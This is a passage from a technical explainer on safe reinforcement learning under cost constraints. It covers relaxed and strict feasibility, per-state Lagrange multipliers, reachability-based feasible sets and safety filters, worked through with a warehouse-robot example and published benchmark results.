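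CPO and ACPO state their recovery steps only for a single limit, so they don't show how to weight violations of several limits. CSPO gives each limit its own multiplier and scales each correction by that cost's sensitivity. In effect, it weights violations by how easily the policy can change them, rather than by how much harm they do.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Theoretical work on how much data constrained learning needs also allows violations, but of a different kind. Let J_R* be the best reward of any feasible policy. Under strict feasibility, the algorithm must return a policy with

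J_R ≥ J_R* − ε and J_C ≤ d.

Under relaxed feasibility, the second condition becomes J_C ≤ d + ε, for a small ε that the designer chooses in advance.

A simplified argument shows why the strict version needs more data. Suppose the algorithm estimates the cost of every policy to within e. For relaxed feasibility, it can search among all policies with an estimated cost of at most d + e. The best feasible policy is among them, and none has a true cost above d + 2e. Setting e to ε/2 therefore keeps any excess over d within ε, regardless of the Slater margin.

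If cost estimates can be off by e, the algorithm has to keep estimated costs below d − e to guarantee strict feasibility, which may exclude the best feasible policy. Only policies with a true cost of at most d − 2e are sure to qualify. One such policy uses the safest policy, whose cost is ζ below the limit, a fraction 2e/ζ of the time and the best feasible policy otherwise. If rewards span a range R, this mixture loses at most 2eR/ζ in reward, so e can be no larger than εζ/(2R) to guarantee a loss of at most ε. The number of samples grows as 1/e², and so as 1/ζ².

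For the robot, R is 10. Suppose the designer accepts a reward shortfall of 0.5. At a limit of 5, the margin is 3 and costs must be estimated to within 0.075. At a limit of 2.3, the margin is 0.3 and costs must be estimated to within 0.0075, which takes 100 times as many samples. Under relaxed feasibility, estimating costs to within 0.25 is enough at both limits. Buckley and colleagues' 2025 bounds also depend on the margin only when they allow no violation.

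This allowance differs from loosening a limit after training fails. The designer fixes ε before seeing any results and doesn't raise it if the reward is disappointing. Because ε covers the error in estimating costs, the designer can make it as small as they like with enough data. The reward target still comes from the original limit.

Relaxed feasibility can't help when no policy meets the limit d, because J_R*, the reward that the returned policy is supposed to come close to, doesn't exist. With a nominal limit of 1 and ε = 0.1, the robot would need a policy with a cost of at most 1.1, but the lowest possible cost is 2. Setting ε to 1 would let the robot idle, but choosing that value to permit idling amounts to raising the limit to 2.

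## What if the limit can be met in some situations but not in others?

A cost limit can be impossible to meet from a few starting states but easy to meet from the rest. Suppose the warehouse robot starts nine in ten runs in a charging bay, where idling costs 0, going carefully costs 3 and going direct costs 9, with the usual rewards of 0, 4 and 10. It starts the other runs jammed in a doorway, where it can either back out, which costs 20 and earns nothing, or push on, which costs 30 and earns 12.

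The minimum achievable average cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2, so no policy meets the nominal limit of 1, although every bay run could meet it. A single multiplier would keep rising until the robot idled in the bay too. This happens whenever doorway starts make up more than 5 per cent of runs.

If the designer raises the average limit, the best policy spends the extra cost wherever it earns the most reward:

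| Average limit | Bay runs | Cost of a bay run | Doorway runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | idle | 0 | back out | 0 |
| 2.9 | careful on a third, otherwise idle | 1 | back out | 1.2 |
| 4.7 | careful | 3 | back out | 3.6 |
| 5.7 | careful | 3 | push on | 4.8 |
| 11.1 | direct | 9 | push on | 10.2 |

When the limit is raised above 2, the robot first incurs the extra cost in the bay runs, where it is unnecessary. Between limits of 4.7 and 5.7, the robot incurs the extra cost in the doorway runs, where it starts doing more harm than it has to.

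An average limit of 2.9 works well here, because bay runs then cost 1 and the robot backs out of the doorway. But to find that number, the designer has to know how often runs start in the doorway and how much backing out costs. If doorway starts become half as common and the robot retrains under the same limit, each bay run can cost 2. A statewise rule avoids this by keeping the limit of 1 wherever some policy can meet it and minimizing cost everywhere else.

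### A multiplier for every state

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, train a robot this way. Write V_R^π(s) and V_C^π(s) for the expected discounted reward and cost of policy π from starting state s. A state is infeasible if V_C^π(s) exceeds d under every policy. Each state has its own multiplier λ(s), and the policy maximises the average over starting states of

V_R^π(s) − λ(s)(V_C^π(s) − d).

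A continuous environment has too many states to store a separate multiplier for each, so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs λ(s). The dual update adjusts λ(s) according to the cost from s alone, so the multiplier indicates what kind of state the robot is in:

| Multiplier λ(s) | Meaning | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| zero | the limit is slack | the bay at a limit of 10 |
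| positive and finite | the limit binds | the bay at a limit of 1, where λ is 4/3 |
| grows without bound | no policy can meet the limit | the doorway at a limit of 1 |

The first two rows follow from the standard condition that, at an optimum, λ(s) times the gap between cost and limit is zero. For the third row, Ma and colleagues apply the growth argument for a single multiplier to each infeasible state separately. In the doorway, the violation is at least 19, so with a step size of 0.1 the multiplier rises by at least 1.9 per update, more than the 1.2 it must exceed to make the robot back out. The bay's multiplier is unaffected.

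That independence is only approximate in a network, where raising λ for one state also changes it for similar states. Training also ends before any multiplier reaches infinity, so Ma and colleagues treat values above a threshold as infinite. In their obstacle tasks they set the threshold to 2, based on the average size of the reward gradient relative to the cost gradient. A threshold based on an average can misclassify individual cases. The original warehouse robot needs a multiplier of 1 when the limit is 6 and 4 when the limit is 2.5, so a threshold of 2 would wrongly mark the second limit as infeasible. A high λ(s), like a single multiplier that keeps rising, doesn't prove that the limit is infeasible, but it shows the designer in which states the limit is hard to meet.

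### Fewer dangerous episodes, at lower reward

Ma and colleagues tested the method on two Safety Gym tasks in which at most 10 per cent of steps could be unsafe. They called an episode dangerous if it broke that limit, and ran 100 test episodes with the final networks:

| Task and method | Return | Unsafe steps (%) | Dangerous episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button, Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4 | 3 |
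| Point-Button, TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5 | 52 |
| Point-Button, PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1 | 66 |
| Point-Button, CPO | 25.7 | 13.2 | 73 |
| Car-Goal, Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1 | 8 |
| Car-Goal, PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8 | 47 |
| Car-Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3 | 69 |
| Car-Goal, CPO | 18.6 | 16.7 | 77 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average in Car-Goal, but nearly half its episodes were dangerous. Feasible Actor-Critic had far fewer dangerous episodes, but its average was also well below the limit. An ordinary Lagrangian method aiming for 6 per cent would probably have had fewer dangerous episodes too, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the separate multipliers.

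Some loss of reward is to be expected under a statewise limit. When every starting state is feasible, a policy that meets the limit from each one also meets it on average, so a statewise limit allows no policies that an average limit forbids. Ma and colleagues prove this, but also claim that the best reward under statewise limits is at least as high as under an average limit. Both results can hold only if the two rewards are equal. The proof of the second result relies on a lemma that minimising a jointly convex function over one of its variables gives a concave function, but the function it gives is convex.

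The evidence that multipliers identify infeasible states comes from two selected episodes. In one, moving blocks surrounded the agent and λ(s) rose above 2. The agent turned round and waited, the blocks moved away, and the multiplier fell. This is the intended behaviour, but nobody independently checked that the state was infeasible when the blocks surrounded the agent. Ma and colleagues also describe a braking task whose infeasible states can be calculated exactly, but they use it to show how poorly an average limit captures the boundary of those states, not to test the multiplier network.

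### The set of states from which harm is avoidable

In that braking task, a car can slow down by at most 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from an obstacle at that speed, it hasn't hit anything yet, but a collision is already unavoidable.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, build their method on this distinction. A function h(s) is positive when state s breaks the constraint, and its size measures how badly. The safety value of a policy is the worst violation on the path it follows from s:

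V_h^π(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t).

The optimal safety value V_h*(s) is the lowest safety value any policy can achieve from state s. If it is zero or less, some policy can ensure that the constraint is never violated, and the feasible set contains all such states. For the car, let h be minus the distance to the obstacle. At 12 metres, V_h* is −2 because the car can stop 2 metres short of the obstacle. At 8 metres, it is 2 because the car would go 2 metres too far even under full braking.

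An agent can learn the safety value one step at a time, because the worst violation from s is either the one now or the worst one from the next state s′:

V_h^π(s) = max{h(s), V_h^π(s′)}.

From starting states in the feasible set, the policy maximises reward subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0. From all other starting states, it minimises V_h^π(s) regardless of reward.

Nobody knows the feasible set before training, so Yu and colleagues use the same formula in every state, maximising the average of V_R^π(s) − λ(s)V_h^π(s). The multiplier λ(s) can settle in a feasible state but would grow for ever in an infeasible one, so they cap it at a large value λ_max. They prove that the solution approaches that of the two-part problem as λ_max goes to infinity. As with a single capped multiplier, a finite cap keeps the worst violation from a given state within R/λ_max of the smallest possible one, where R is the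 range of rewards achievable from that state.

A very high cap causes a different problem. With a cap of 100, the doorway runs, which are a tenth of the total, would put a combined weight of 0.1 × 100 = 10 on cost, compared with 0.9 × 4/3 = 1.2 from the bay. A policy that chose separately in each state wouldn't be affected, but in a neural network the doorway could dominate the updates and make the robot perform worse in the bay. Ma and colleagues warn that continuing to optimise infeasible states damages performance.

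### The order of the learning rates

Yu and colleagues prove convergence with three learning rates. The critics, which estimate reward and safety value, use the fastest rate β₁, the policy uses β₂, and the multiplier uses the slowest rate β₃. Each rate must shrink slowly enough that its sum over all updates is infinite, but quickly enough that the sum of its squares is finite. The ratios β₂/β₁ and β₃/β₂ must also shrink to zero, so that the policy barely changes while the critics settle, and the multiplier barely changes while the policy settles. If the multiplier moved faster, it would react to violations that policy updates were already correcting.

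Under these conditions, training converges to a locally optimal policy in a finite environment without randomness, provided that some policy is safe from every feasible starting state. The experiments keep the order of the rates but not their shrinking ratios. In a task with a simulated quadrotor, the critics' rate fell from 0.0001 to 0.000001 and the policy's from 0.00002 to 0.000001, so β₂/β₁ rose from 0.2 to 1. (The policy also updated only once for every four critic updates, which kept it slower.)

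The learned feasible set closely matched the exact one in a simple system, a point that accelerates along a line. The quadrotor learned to follow a circle without leaving a permitted range of heights. Some of its training runs started outside that range, but in all four test positions it could stay safe by hovering. The tests therefore didn't measure whether it minimised harm when harm was unavoidable.

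### When the learned set is wrong

If the critic wrongly rates the doorway as safe, the multiplier there falls to zero and the robot keeps going, incurring a cost of 30 instead of 20. If it wrongly rates the bay as unsafe, the multiplier there rises to its cap and the robot idles when it could be working.

Discounting causes errors of the first kind. To make learning converge, Yu and colleagues train the critic towards

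(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}.

Suppose an unavoidable violation of size 1 is n steps away, and h is −1 until then. The true safety value is 1, but the discounted value is 2γⁿ − 1. With γ at 0.99, as in their experiments, the discounted value is negative once n reaches 69, so the state looks feasible. This error does little harm for a car that can stop within a few steps, but it matters for vehicles such as heavy ships, where a collision may be unavoidable long before it happens.

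Randomness can cause the opposite problem. If people may step in front of the warehouse robot, no state is certain to stay safe forever, so under a strict reading of the rule the robot should ignore reward everywhere. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that compute sets of safe states, note that planning for the worst possible disturbance can be too cautious. They suggest probabilistic models as an alternative, which means accepting some chance of harm and choosing a limit for it.

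Minimising the worst violation also ignores how long the violation lasts. A robot that blocks a doorway for an hour has the same peak violation as one that blocks it for a minute. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead uses the discounted sum of costs, which counts the size and frequency of violations. Under some assumptions, its method guarantees that the agent returns to the feasible set with the least total violation whenever a return is possible.

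### Collisions and budgets

A rule of no violations suits collisions, where one bad step can do the harm. With a budget for energy or motor wear, however, each step is harmless until the total is too high. To handle this, Yu and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state and require that it never fall below zero.

This makes the budget apply to every run. With a budget of 5 per run, the original warehouse robot can go carefully, at a cost of 3, but can never go direct, at a cost of 9. Its reward is 4, compared with 6 under an average limit of 5. The stricter rule makes sense if the cost is battery charge, because a robot with a flat battery stops in the aisle. If the cost is the electricity bill, only the average matters, so the designer gives up 2 units of reward without any benefit.

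### Later methods and truly infeasible states

The direct successor to Feasible Actor-Critic assumes that the infeasible case doesn't arise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to stop the oscillations that Ma and colleagues reported. They blame two effects of using a network. It spreads high multipliers from hazards to safe states nearby, and as the policy changes, it forgets valid penalties in states that are still hazardous. Their method adds a quadratic penalty on violations and trains the network towards the target

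max{0, λ(s) + ρF(s)},

where F(s) is the discounted number of unsafe steps from s and ρ is the strength of the penalty, capped at 5. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, it had the best overall balance of return and cost.

The convergence proof compares the multipliers with a finite optimal solution, which doesn't exist if any starting state is infeasible. In an infeasible state, F(s) stays above some positive number, so the multiplier's target rises at every update. The experiments loosen the limit on F from 0 to 0.1 by default, to prevent overcautious policies. With a discount factor of 0.99, that permits a 10 per cent chance of one immediate unsafe step, or a certain unsafe step at least 230 steps away. The same allowance applies in every state, whether or not a policy could have met the original limit there.

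Two other recent methods aim to keep the agent safe from the start. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) updates the policy so that runs from the given starting states stay safe. It defines feasibility relative to the current policy, so a better policy might handle a state classed as infeasible. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) confines exploration to state-action pairs from which the agent can always continue safely. Neither aim can be achieved in a run where the agent starts jammed in a doorway.

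*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) presents a method that learns from recorded data. Like Yu and colleagues' method, it maximises reward in states from which the limit can be met and minimises the size of future violations in states from which it cannot.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, also measured what happens from infeasible starts. They train one network to pursue reward and a second, the filter, to correct its actions. If a_0 is the proposed action, the filter looks for the action a that minimises

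‖a − a_0‖² + λ max(0, Q_h(s, a) + δ),

where Q_h(s, a) is the predicted worst violation after taking a, and δ is a safety margin. When some actions are safe, the filter picks one close to the proposal. When none are, a high λ makes it pick nearly the least harmful action.

With a finite λ, the predicted harm is within D²/λ of the minimum, where D is the greatest distance between any two actions. For two controls that each range from −1 to 1, D² is 8, so with λ = 100 the predicted harm is at most 0.08 above the minimum. The corresponding bound for Yu and colleagues' method has the range of rewards as its numerator, so a task with higher rewards needs a higher cap. The filter doesn't need this adjustment because its objective doesn't include reward.

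Zhang, Singh and colleagues compared FAITH with four other approaches, including Yu and colleagues' method, on the accelerating point and a Safety Gym task. FAITH tied for the lowest peak harm from infeasible starts and had the highest return among methods with no violations from feasible ones. They also trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints to keep clear of a person. In a simulated walking task, the robot was safe 99.95 per cent of the time and kept 97 per cent of the return it earned without the filter. When a strong push made it impossible to both stay upright and avoid the person, the robot learned to fall away from the person. However, the filter depends on a discounted critic much like Yu and colleagues'. If the critic wrongly predicted harm from every action, the robot might fall over when it could have kept walking.
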